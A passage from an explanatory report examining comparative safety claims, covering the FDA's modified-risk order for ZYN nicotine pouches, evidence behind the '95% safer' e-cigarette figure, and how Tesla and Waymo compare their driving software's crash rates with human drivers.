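In the other part, researchers followed ZYN users for ten weeks, and the share who also smoked fell from 15.9% to 8.1%. But 49% of the ZYN users dropped out, and the company reported switching only for those who finished. If smokers dropped out at the same rate as everyone else and none of the dropouts gave up cigarettes, only about a quarter of the smokers switched, rather than about half. The FDA acknowledged that the effect of the dropouts was unclear and concluded only that "some proportion" of smokers find ZYN a suitable substitute, which the evidence does support.

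In a national survey from September 2022, 24.8% of adults who used nicotine pouches also smoked. The FDA thought many of them might be giving up cigarettes. There is some evidence for this, since smokers who had tried to quit in the past year were more likely to use pouches than those who had not (1.6% versus 0.6%). But a single survey can't show whether someone is still switching or has settled into using both.

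### Newcomers and young people

In assessing uptake by adults, the FDA relied mainly on a finding that only 1.8% of those who had ever used pouches had not used another tobacco product first. Pouches were therefore "not typically a product of tobacco use initiation". That is reassuring, but 41.4% of the adults using pouches in September 2022 had never been smokers, according to the same review. Many had presumably come from e-cigarettes or chewing tobacco. The comparison with cigarettes is not relevant to them, and whether ZYN lowered their risk depends on what they used before and whether they would otherwise have stopped.

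The survey is also old for a market growing this fast. It found that 0.4% of adults used pouches, while a different national survey in 2024, with a somewhat looser definition of use, found 2.1%. People who start using a product once it is popular may differ from its early users.

In 2025, 1.7% of middle and high school students were using nicotine pouches. Among high school students, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2022 to 2.3% in 2025, though it was stable between 2024 and 2025. These figures cover all brands, but 69.2% of the students who used pouches named ZYN as their usual brand. The FDA described youth use as "relatively low", which is fair for now, but it also pointed out that such trends can shift quickly.

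Nicotine pouches also pose a risk to small children. US poison centres recorded 181 cases involving pouches of all brands in the second quarter of 2022 and 906 in the first quarter of 2025. Where the age was known, about three-quarters of the cases were children under five. The centres recorded no deaths and only three cases with a major effect over the three years, but they did not or could not follow up about half of the cases. The FDA responded that ZYN comes in child-resistant cans and that the company must keep reporting injuries. The break-even rule counts only users, so it leaves this harm out. A full calculation of total harm would have to include it, although on the recorded outcomes it would be small compared with the deaths from smoking.

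### What people took from the claim

For the new application, Swedish Match ran an online study with 3,450 adults, including 1,010 smokers and 610 people aged 21 to 24 who had never regularly used tobacco. Half of each group saw a ZYN advertisement with the claim and half saw one without it. The study assigned each new participant to whichever version had fewer people so far, rather than at random. This kept the two audiences equal in size but did not guarantee that they were alike.

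Among smokers, 48% of those who saw the claim thought ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than cigarettes, compared with 44% of those who did not. Swedish Match did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. With about 505 smokers in each group, and assuming assignment was effectively random, the four-point gap has a margin of error of roughly six points, so it could easily be chance. The FDA pointed out that the pattern was consistent across groups and diseases. It also cited a randomised trial by other researchers, which found that the same claim had a significant but fairly small effect when used on a pouch with no brand name.

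The largest shift the FDA described was among young adults who had never regularly used tobacco. In this group, 31.5% of those who saw the claim thought ZYN was less likely than cigarettes to cause mouth cancer, compared with 21% of those who did not see it. Sampling error alone cannot explain a gap this large, though this was one of many comparisons. Those who saw the claim also rated ZYN's absolute risk of mouth cancer somewhat lower (3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7). They had learned something true, but could not benefit from it because they were not regular tobacco users to begin with.

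Most participants understood that ZYN still carries some risk. With or without the claim, 82% of smokers and 92% of the young non-users rejected the statement that ZYN is risk free, and more than 80% of both groups knew it contains addictive nicotine.

Smokers were less likely to understand that they had to stop smoking cigarettes completely to get the benefit. For this, the FDA relied on an older study of the same sentence with a snus brand's name in it. Researchers asked smokers how many cigarettes a day they could smoke alongside the product and still lower their risk of disease. The company counted zero as the correct answer. Among older smokers, 34% gave that answer without the claim and 44% with it. Among younger smokers, the figures were 45% and 56%. The claim improved these answers by more than it changed beliefs about lung cancer in the newer study. The FDA judged smokers' understanding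 "adequate", although more than half of the older smokers who had just read the words "instead of cigarettes" answered incorrectly.

The case is weakest in comparing ZYN with a smoker's safest option, which is to quit altogether, possibly with nicotine patches or gum. Before participants saw the advertisement, Swedish Match asked them how risky they thought quitting was. It did not ask again afterwards, so the study could not show whether the claim made ZYN look as good as quitting. In the study, 27% of smokers who saw the claim thought ZYN had a lower lung cancer risk than approved stop-smoking medicines, compared with 23% of those who did not see it. The claim does not support that belief, since it mentions only cigarettes. The FDA responded that people still rated the medicines as less risky when they scored each product separately, and that smokers who saw the claim were no less inclined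 to quit. It ordered the company to study the comparison with quitting after the launch, although it could have asked for this evidence first.

### Monitoring

The order, one of the FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* (2026), lasts five years and requires Swedish Match to track who takes up ZYN, what they used before, and whether they stop smoking or both smoke and use ZYN. The company must report every year on sales, injuries, use by young people and what consumers understand. It must also hand over unpublished research, including surveys of members of its rewards programme.

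The company must send the FDA its advertisements 30 days before using them, but it does not need the agency's approval. This requirement lasts the full five years for television and radio advertisements and six months for all others. The FDA only recommends other restrictions, such as avoiding influencers and keeping ZYN displays away from sweets. The company may not tell consumers that the FDA has "approved" ZYN, which guards against a repeat of the FTC tar ratings.

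The FDA can withdraw the order if the product stops benefiting the population, for example after a "significant increase" in use by young people, but it has not defined "significant". When the FDA made the decision, high school use had already risen by more than half in three years. Without a figure set in advance, the company and its critics will probably disagree about whether any later rise is significant, and by then the product will have many more users.

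### What the claim adds

The main difficulty with the decision is that the claim barely seemed to change behaviour. In the 3,450-person study, it had no effect on intention to use ZYN among people who smoked, had given up or had never regularly used tobacco. All the switching in the company's earlier research took place without the claim. ZYN was already on sale and would have stayed on sale if the FDA had refused the claim. The population benefit therefore comes from the product, and there is very little evidence that the claim adds to it.

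One answer is that subsection (g)(1) requires the *product*, as consumers actually use it, to benefit the population. On that reading, a company never has to show that the claim itself does any good. But the FDA had already found that ZYN met a public health standard when it allowed the product on the market. If the same benefit counts again, the population requirement adds little for a product already on sale, unless the claim itself looks likely to do harm.

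The FDA also argued that many people in the study already used pouches, including 19.4% of the smokers, so their intentions may have had little room to rise. This is not very convincing, because about four in five of the smokers did not use pouches, and smokers' average intention was between 2.5 and 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The FDA's better argument is that a real campaign would repeat the claim many times, while the study showed it once. It thought repetition could help people who use both products give up cigarettes, but repetition could also influence non-users. The FDA acknowledged this for young people, since those who think a product is less risky are more likely to take it up later, and it relied on monitoring to catch the problem.

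The FDA's outside advisers, the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee, discussed the application on 22 January 2026. They generally agreed that ZYN is less dangerous than smoking and that people did not take the claim to mean ZYN was harmless. They expected the claim to have "minimal impact" on smokers' behaviour, and thought its value would depend on whether the advertising reached older smokers and missed the young. Most did not expect the claim to affect young people's use much, because they thought marketing, social media and fashion mattered more. A few worried that it would add to the effect of marketing. One member raised risks that the claim leaves out, including those in pregnancy and for people with heart disease.

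The FDA also received 178 public comments. Some commenters warned that the claim could weaken smokers' motivation to quit, draw them away from approved medicines or bring former smokers back to nicotine. Others objected to the marketing, including Formula 1 sponsorship, viral promotion on social media and a loyalty scheme with expensive rewards. The FDA's communications staff shared some of these concerns. They said the company's advertising strategy appeared to target younger adults and did not fully match the profile of people who smoke. This may be the strongest objection, because the health benefit depends on smokers switching, and even an accurate claim can do no good if most of the people who see it do not smoke.

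Supporters of harm reduction, who favour giving smokers less dangerous sources of nicotine instead of insisting that they quit, think that regulators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They believe smokers are entitled to a true statement about a product that might save their lives, whether or not a survey shows that it changes their plans. The company's study supports their case well. Among smokers who did not see the claim, fewer than half thought ZYN had a lower risk of lung cancer than cigarettes. The rest were wrong or unsure about a very large difference, and until June 2026 the manufacturer could not correct them in its advertising. Bret Koplow, the acting head of the FDA's tobacco centre, defended the decision similarly, saying that smokers need clear information to make "informed choices".

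This argument supports the decision better than the FDA's findings on behaviour do. If the claim changes nobody's behaviour, allowing it does little harm. If it does change behaviour, the less favourable snus figures imply that it would have to attract about five newcomers for each extra smoker who switched before cardiovascular deaths rose. That might happen if the advertising reached mostly young non-smokers, but it is unlikely if the audience was mostly smokers. The order largely lets the company decide whom the advertising reaches.

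### Earlier orders

Before ZYN, the FDA had authorised claims for four other brands. The dates are in its list of *Modified Risk Granted Orders*.

| Product | Route | What the company may claim | First order and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General snus | Risk, (g)(1) | The same sentence as for ZYN, with a different name | October 2019; renewed November 2024 |
| IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it | Exposure, (g)(2) | Switching completely from cigarettes significantly reduces exposure to harmful chemicals | July 2020; renewed April 2026 |
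| VLN, a very low-nicotine cigarette | Exposure, (g)(2) | "95% less nicotine" and similar statements | December 2021; renewal under review from May 2026 |
| Copenhagen Classic Snuff | Risk, (g)(1) | Switching completely from cigarettes reduces the risk of lung cancer | March 2023 |

The IQOS case shows how slow renewal can be. According to an FDA presentation, *Modified Risk Tobacco Products Renewal Applications for Philip Morris Products S.A* (2025), the first orders were valid until July 2024, and the company applied to renew them a year earlier. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in its *Comments to FDA on IQOS MRTP renewal* (2025), argued that most IQOS users would not get the promised reduction in exposure because of how they used the device. It also complained that there was no recent research on how consumers understood the claim. The FDA concluded that the new evidence was generally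 consistent with the old, and in April 2026 it renewed the orders for five years.

VLN is the hardest of the four to justify, because it is an ordinary burning cigarette except for its nicotine content. The FDA concluded that someone who smokes VLN as often and in the same way as other cigarettes will not significantly reduce their risk of disease. The expected benefit comes from smoking less, since cigarettes with so little nicotine are less addictive. The claim "95% less nicotine" is therefore true but easy to misread, as "low tar" was.

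The manufacturer, 22nd Century Group, proposed to deal with this by adding a disclaimer that included the words "Less nicotine does NOT mean safer." In its order letter for VLN, the FDA recommended the disclaimer but required the statement "Helps you smoke less". It worried that a badly designed disclaimer could confuse people or have the opposite effect, and it ordered a study to find out. The company told the FDA in December 2023 that it would drop the disclaimer, and its *Modified Risk Tobacco Products Application Renewal for MR0000159* (2025) confirms that it has done so. The order expires on 23 December 2026. The FDA's page for the VLN applications lists the renewal as entering scientific review on 12 May.

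The ZYN order was still the most recent on the FDA's list in August 2026, and no one appears to have challenged it in court. Paediatricians, public health groups and parents sued the FDA in July, as Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reported, but their case is about permission to sell. They object to a new enforcement policy that lets e-cigarettes reach the market without the review the law requires.

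## E-cigarettes and the claim that they are 95% safer

The sentence that Swedish Match is allowed to print about ZYN gives no figure for the difference in risk. In 2015, Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, gave one for e-cigarettes, announcing that they were "around 95% less harmful than tobacco". The figure was probably close to correct. But American teenagers, many of them non-smokers, took up vaping in large numbers, and about half of British smokers now think vaping is at least as harmful as smoking.

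### Where the figure came from

Public Health England took its 95% figure from an expert panel, as *A Comparative Health Risk Assessment of Electronic Cigarettes and Conventional Cigarettes* records. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The panel scored 12 products on 14 criteria, seven for harm to the user and seven for harm to other people. On each criterion, the worst product scored 100, and a harmless one would have scored zero. The panel then weighted the criteria by importance and added up the scores. Cigarettes came out at 100, small cigars at 64, pipes at 21, and everything else, including e-cigarettes, at 15 or below. The agency's figure uses only the scores for harm to the user.

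The scores were the panel's judgements, not measured rates of disease. The paper acknowledged that there was little hard evidence for most of the products on most of the criteria. The Lancet emphasised this in a hostile editorial, *E-cigarettes Public Health England's evidence-based confusion*, which the Southeast Asian anti-smoking group SEATCA reposted. The editorial also objected that one panel member had been a consultant to an e-cigarette distributor and that the BBC had reported the 95% as a certainty.

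Later evidence supports a large gap, at least for cancer. The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025) assessed an application to sell Juul, the e-cigarette that dominated the US market in the late 2010s. The agency's toxicologists estimated that its lifetime cancer risk was below 5% of that from a standard research cigarette. They calculated this from the chemicals in the product because nobody has vaped long enough for researchers to measure cancer rates directly. The risk of other diseases is less clear, and the same review mentions some evidence linking vaping to heart, lung and mouth disease.

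Academics at King's College London led a much larger evidence review for the English government in 2022. According to the HRB National Drugs Library, they concluded that vaping poses "a small fraction of the risks of smoking" in the short and medium term, but is not risk-free, especially for people who have never smoked. They found little evidence on longer-term effects. They thought 95% was still broadly accurate for the periods they could judge, but preferred to say "a small fraction". Their preference seems right, because the evidence isn't precise enough to tell 95% from 90%. Under the break-even rule, that difference cuts the number of newcomers allowed per switcher from 19 to 9.

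### Juul in American schools

In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of US high school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. On 9 September 2019, the FDA sent the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs a *Warning Letter* (2019) based partly on testimony to Congress about a Juul representative's talk at a school. According to the FDA's announcement, the representative told students that Juul was "much safer than cigarettes" and "totally safe", and that the "FDA would approve it any day". Global Key Solutions' summary of the letter, *FDA WARNING_LETTER*, also includes the phrase "99% safer".

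Juul broke the law by making these claims without a modified risk order, so the FDA did not need to show that any of them were false. AP (2019) reported that the agency also raised concerns, in a separate letter, about the slogan "Make the Switch", which it thought implied that Juul posed less risk than cigarettes.

The claim that Juul was "totally safe" was false, though "much safer than cigarettes" was probably true and could have been useful to a smoker in the audience. But for a student who did not smoke, the relevant comparison was with using no nicotine, and Juul was more dangerous than that.

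Nobody has shown how much of the rise in youth vaping came from beliefs about safety. The FDA's review emphasises flavours most. When the agency began enforcing its rules against flavoured pods, students moved to flavoured disposables, whose share among high school vapers rose from 2.4% in 2019 to 26.5% in 2020. Students who mainly wanted a safer alternative to cigarettes would have had less reason to switch.

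Vaping among high school students has since fallen, to 14.1% in 2022 (Keep It Sacred's *Notes from the Field*), 10.0% in 2023 and 7.8% in 2024 (both from Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues' *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*). Among middle and high school students together, the rate fell from 20% in 2019 (Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*) to 5.2% in 2025, the latest year in the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*. But 29.6% of the high school students who vaped in 2025 did so every day, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA Authorization of JUUL is a Threat to Kids* (2026).

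### Smokers who do not believe it

In Britain, the more common error is to overestimate the risk of vaping compared with smoking. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), an anti-smoking charity, commissions a large survey every year. In 2022, 27% of smokers thought vaping was as risky as smoking or riskier, and in 2023 just under 40% did, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Four in ten smokers believe vaping is as harmful*. By 2026 the figure was 52%, according to ASH's *Use of Vapes Among Adults in Great Britain 2026* (2026). The share nearly doubled in four years, even though British health authorities had been publicising since 2015 that vaping is less harmful than smoking.

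People who have used vapes to quit are less likely to believe that vaping is at least as harmful as smoking. In the 2024 survey, 60% of smokers who had never vaped believed this, compared with 24% of people who had given up smoking in the previous five years (Drink and Drugs News' *Nearly 3m people used vapes to quit smoking in last five years*). This may be because the belief keeps smokers from trying vapes, or because trying them corrects it. Confusion about nicotine probably contributes to the belief. Only 11% of smokers knew that nicotine causes little or none of the harm of smoking, according to MedicalBrief's account of the 2022 review.

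Clinicians are not much help in comparing the risks. *U.S. healthcare provider risk perceptions of tobacco and nicotine-containing products* reports how 700 clinicians rated products on a scale from 0 ("no risk") to 100 ("substantial risk"). Their average ratings were 95.9 for cigarettes and 79.5 for e-cigarettes. The scale does not measure ratios, but these ratings are hard to reconcile with e-cigarettes carrying less than 5% of the cancer risk of cigarettes.

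How much harm the disbelief does depends on whether vaping helps people quit. Cochrane's systematic review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies and 29,861 adults who smoked. Of every 100 people who try to quit with a nicotine e-cigarette, 8 to 10 stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 who use nicotine replacement such as patches or gum and 5 who have no support or only counselling. In the 11 trials comparing e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement, which included 4,114 people, those given e-cigarettes were about 60% more likely to quit. CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* gives the risk ratio as 1.61 (95% interval 1.23 to 2.12).

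Cochrane rates that finding as high-certainty evidence, but is less sure about the comparison with no support because participants knew what they were getting. A respiratory pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) pointed out that the trials don't show vaping works better than the best nicotine replacement, a patch combined with something faster-acting. The review also covers only regulated products.

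By ASH's figures, roughly 3 million British smokers hold the mistaken belief. If each of them made one attempt to quit with a vape instead of without help, about 90,000 to 160,000 more would succeed. Correcting the belief could achieve at most that in one round of quit attempts, because many smokers would not act on the information. The ZYN claim, for example, barely changed anyone's intentions.

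### The break-even rule on British figures

ASH estimates that 5.5 million British adults vape, of whom 3.3 million used to smoke and 1.7 million still do. Another 370,000 vapers are aged 11 to 17, according to ASH's *Youth vaping fact sheet 2026* (2026). Suppose, pessimistically, that none of the adults who still smoke has cut down and that none of the teenagers would have smoked if they didn't vape. Vaping then reduces total harm only if the benefit to ex-smokers who would otherwise still smoke exceeds the harm of vaping to all 5.9 million vapers.

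| If vaping is | 5.9 million vapers suffer as much harm as | Share of the 3.3 million ex-smokers who would otherwise have to be smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% safer | 0.29 million smokers | 9% |
| 80% safer | 1.2 million smokers | 36% |
| 50% safer | 2.9 million smokers | 89% |

The Cochrane figures give a rough idea of the true share. If 8 to 10 people in 100 quit with a vape and 5 quit without one, between 38 and 50% of the successful quitters would otherwise have gone on smoking, at least for the six months the trials followed them. That is far above 9% and just above 36%, so even on harsh assumptions, vaping in Britain probably reduces total harm if it is at least 80% safer than smoking. Some of the 3.3 million may have started vaping only after they quit, which would lower the share. Murray, Evison and Callister (2022), in *Nicotine or tobacco abstinence?*, similarly work out the net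 harm of e-cigarettes against licensed nicotine products for a range of possible risks from vaping.

The calculation cannot determine the long-term risk, which is the first column of the table. It also assumes that people vape for about as long as they would have smoked, but a 15-year-old may vape for decades. And it gives no weight to addiction itself, which many parents would count as a harm.

Vaping among American teenagers is another problem. The 2019 survey implies that about 5.3 million of them vaped. If vaping is 95% safer than smoking, about 280,000 smokers switching for good would offset the harm to all of these teenagers, provided none went on to cigarettes. If one in ten started smoking because of vaping, about 800,000 smokers would have to switch. A review cited in *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* found that young non-smokers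 who vape are about three times as likely to start smoking as those who don't. A second review found a similar link but could not tell whether vaping was the cause, since teenagers willing to try one product may be willing to try both. Only 1.4% of US students smoked in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect, though the rate might have been even lower without vaping.

### Britain and the United States

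British health authorities recommended vaping to smokers, and in 2023 the government offered a million of them free starter kits. The US has never allowed an e-cigarette company to make a modified risk claim. If official endorsement made a large difference, smoking should have fallen faster in Britain than in the US.

It is not obvious that the 95% claim helped reduce smoking. King's College London's *Clearing the smoke* reports that smoking in England fell from 19.8% of adults in 2011 to 13.9% as vaping spread. But cigarette smoking also fell in the US, from 19.0% in 2011 to 14.0% in 2019, according to the National Health Interview Survey. More recent British figures suggest that vaping may be replacing smoking. Between 2020 and 2026, daily vaping rose from 4.5% to 7.8% of adults while daily smoking fell from 9.7% to 6.6% (Asian Trader's *Daily vaping overtakes smoking*). Yet ASH's estimate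 for all smoking, daily or not, stayed at 13% from 2021 to 2025 before falling to 11%.

Youth vaping is now about equally common in Britain and the United States. In Britain, 6% of 11- to 17-year-olds vape and 4.8% smoke. Among US middle and high school students, 5.2% vape and 1.4% smoke. The surveys define use differently, so small gaps mean little. Britain avoided anything like the American peak of 2019, but it also capped nicotine at about a third of the strength of Juul's standard American pods. Taxes, flavours and enforcement differed too, so no one can isolate the effect of the 95% claim.

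### The right to know

Lynn Kozlowski, an American tobacco researcher, has argued since the early 2000s that smokers have a right to accurate information about relative risk. In *"Not safe" is not enough* (2005), Kozlowski and Edwards based this right on personal autonomy and compared it to informed consent in medicine. They criticised the standard warning that no tobacco product is safe, which is true but gives smokers no information about how much the products differ in risk. The FDA still uses this warning, and said "There is no safe tobacco product" when it authorised Juul in July 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025).

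In 2016 Kozlowski and David Sweanor, who had served on the 2014 panel, likened withholding such information to a quarantine. A government may confine people to stop an epidemic, but only if it has good evidence of serious danger. They thought health authorities should meet a similar standard before withholding information from smokers, and that fear of increased uptake alone did not meet it.

The usual objection is that a company can aim a true claim at people who would not otherwise smoke. When the FDA authorised Juul, a group of senators complained in a letter published by Senator Durbin's office (2025) that the brand had addicted millions of children, "many of whom would have never picked up a cigarette". This is a serious objection to letting Juul choose its audience, but a weak reason to keep the truth from smokers. The right Kozlowski describes belongs to the person who needs the information,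 and that doesn't mean the manufacturer should provide it. A leaflet inside cigarette packets, for example, would reach smokers and few others.

It is also unclear whether overestimating the relative harm of vaping protects young people. In Britain, 62% of 11- to 17-year-olds think vaping is at least as harmful as smoking. That belief may put some of them off vaping, but it also gives those who smoke no reason to switch, and gives those who are going to try one or the other no reason to choose vaping over cigarettes. The 2022 English review warned that campaigns to deter young people by describing the absolute harms of vaping need careful design so that they do not mislead smokers about how those harms compare with smoking's.

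### Juul's return to favour

Juul applied for permission to sell its products in July 2020. The FDA refused in June 2022, suspended the refusal within two weeks and withdrew it in 2024. On 17 July 2025 it authorised the device with tobacco and menthol pods, and on 28 August 2026 it authorised an updated version, Juul2. *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (Perrone, 2026) reports that users can choose whether the new device requires an age check through an app. By August 2026, Juul had paid roughly $3 billion to settle lawsuits over teenage use, and most teenagers who vaped had moved to unauthorised Chinese disposables.

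The FDA's case for the original Juul relied heavily on a company study in which 38 to 52% of smokers had switched completely after two years. The agency compared this with quit rates of 8 to 9% for nicotine replacement. But the people in the study had bought a Juul, so they were presumably keener to switch than most smokers, and in an online randomised trial of the tobacco flavour only about 18% switched. Juul also submitted a model predicting that its products would prevent between 875,000 and 1.25 million early deaths by 2100. In the model, Juul held 35 to 50% of the e-cigarette market throughout, but its actual share had fallen to 17.8% by 2024. The FDA called the projected benefit "likely overestimated" but informative.

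Juul is not on the FDA's list of modified risk orders, so the company still cannot advertise even the agency's own estimate of the cancer risk from Juul products.

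## Tesla, Waymo and the comparison with human drivers

Carmakers, unlike Juul, can make comparative safety claims without asking a regulator first. Tesla and Waymo both compare their software with human drivers, and their results look similar. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles for owners using its Full Self-Driving software, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, or 88% fewer. Waymo, whose robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

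Waymo's figure describes software driving alone, and the evidence behind it is good. Tesla's describes software with a person watching it, compared with people in mostly older cars. Engineers class Tesla's system as Level 2, which means that the driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible. Waymo's is Level 4, which needs no driver within a defined area and set of conditions. (Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service, but the 5.3 million miles come from ordinary owners.)

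### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla's first figures were for Autopilot, an older and simpler system than Full Self-Driving. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives Tesla's claim for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. For Full Self-Driving, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada. That is enough collisions that chance would move the rate by only about 7% either way, but the comparison with human drivers is flawed.

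Road type matters because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that every car, whether a person or software drives it, has 0.2 collisions per million miles on highways and 1 per million elsewhere. In 2025 about 65% of the miles on Full Self-Driving were highway miles, so the software would have 0.48 collisions per million miles. People who did 30% of their driving on highways would have 0.76. The software would look 37% safer without being safer on any road. Road type distorts Autopilot's figures more, since drivers used it mainly on highways. The civil engineer Noah Goodall found that adjusting those figures for road type removed most of the apparent advantage.

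Tesla has since published figures by road type in *Article 39*, a submission meant to persuade European regulators to approve Full Self-Driving. It compares cars using the system to Teslas driven manually, with and without "active safety" features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road | Fewer major collisions than manual Teslas with active safety | Fewer than manual Teslas without it |
|---|---|---|
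| Main urban and regional roads | 69% | 90% |
| Urban collector roads | 50% | 74% |
| Local streets | 40% | 71% |

On highways the reduction against manual Teslas was 44.7%, according to EVwire. These reductions are large, but all are well short of 88% when the comparison car also has active safety. The two columns also imply that on local streets, people driving Teslas with active safety had about half as many major collisions as those driving Teslas without it. Some of that gap may come from differences between the drivers. Even so, part of the advantage over the average American driver probably comes from equipment that a buyer gets without Full Self-Driving.

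The cars in Tesla's "US average" are also more than 12 years old, as Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, where he calls the release "marketing puffery". A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re gives an idea of how much age matters. It found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Those figures imply that the newer cars had about 20% fewer claims than the average, so age does distort Tesla's comparison but could explain only a small part of an eightfold gap.

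A safety comparison can depend heavily on how a company defines a crash. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag deploys, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. But a car can set off another car's airbags without setting off its own. Waymo publishes both counts, and its reduction compared with human drivers is 82% for crashes that set off airbags in any vehicle and 95% for crashes that set off the Waymo's own. Airbags also often don't deploy when a car hits a pedestrian. Counting crashes also gives a different rate from counting crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had one police-reported crash per 540,000 miles, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so there was one crashed vehicle per 304,000 miles. A company that counts its own crashed vehicles has to compare them with the second number. A critic who used the first would make its cars look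 almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

None of these corrections accounts for the driver. Tesla counts a collision against the system if the system was on within five seconds of impact, so a crash still counts if the driver takes the wheel at the last moment. But a collision that the driver prevents isn't counted, so the statistics don't measure how often the software would crash alone. Drivers also choose when to use the system. Tesla acknowledges in its European submission that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that owners may prefer the system in easier conditions.

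Some of Tesla's own wording stays within these limits. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) quotes the company's promise that "under your active supervision, your likelihood of being in a collision goes down". Tesla executives have been less careful. A letter from Senator Markey's office to the federal car-safety regulator listed the finance chief's claim that a car on Full Self-Driving was "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and a chart from Elon Musk with "85% less crashes".

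A supervised Tesla may well have fewer collisions than the same car without the software. Emergency braking activated 74 to 84% less often with the system on, which supports this, but drivers choose when to engage the system, which weakens the comparison. Goodall, quoted in The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*, agreed that the system seemed to be doing fairly well "on the surface" but put little faith in the numbers because of Tesla's "past deceptions". Tesla could settle much of the argument by giving a random half of its owners free trials of the software, then comparing the two halves on all their collisions, whether or not the system was on.

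### Waymo's matched benchmark

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where its cars drive, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Its researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. For Waymo's own crashes, they use the reports that federal rules require, and they count every crash regardless of fault and every injury inside or outside the car. They have published the method in peer-reviewed studies covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, and Waymo now applies it to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

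| Crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is greater. The biggest adjustment is for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which the federal regulator estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so its figures probably understate its advantage in those categories.

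These results all come from the company, but outsiders have reached similar ones. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did the most thorough check, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (interval 60 to 75%). Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

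Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars about 40% less often, but that difference could be chance. A cautious robot that brakes unexpectedly could cause the drivers behind it to crash into it, but there is no sign of that in the data.

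The human benchmark is the least certain part of both the Waymo and IIHS studies. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS estimates 1.27. Waymo includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, while IIHS covers the whole urban area. Even with its lower benchmark, IIHS found that Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, because it also excluded many of Waymo's minor ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing only the mix of crash types. This method can't produce a crash rate, but the results also suggest that Waymo is especially good at avoiding intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

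The injury rate is low partly because many of the cars were empty. In nearly half of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had nobody in it, so there were fewer people to hurt. That reduces injuries overall but doesn't protect someone who rides in the car. Empty cars can't explain the whole gap, since the Waymos also set off far fewer airbags. The findings also cover only mapped city streets with little snow, as Quartz (2026) and Waymo itself note.

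### Drivers who stop watching

The safety of a supervised system depends on how well the driver supervises it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of watching a system drive wears down people's attention, and that many trust it too much. In an IIHS survey published in 2022, 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of those who used Autopilot were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. In 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They set off 3,858 attention warnings in roughly 12,000 miles and learned to respond just enough to stop the warnings from escalating. IIHS also examined insurance and crash data on Nissan's and BMW's partial automation and found no convincing evidence of a safety benefit.

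Chinese press reports are consistent with this. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* found that distraction contributed to 28.7% of crashes involving cars with partial automation and 9.8% of other crashes. This is suggestive at best, because journalists choose which crashes to cover, and a larger share of crashes involving distraction does not mean more crashes per mile.

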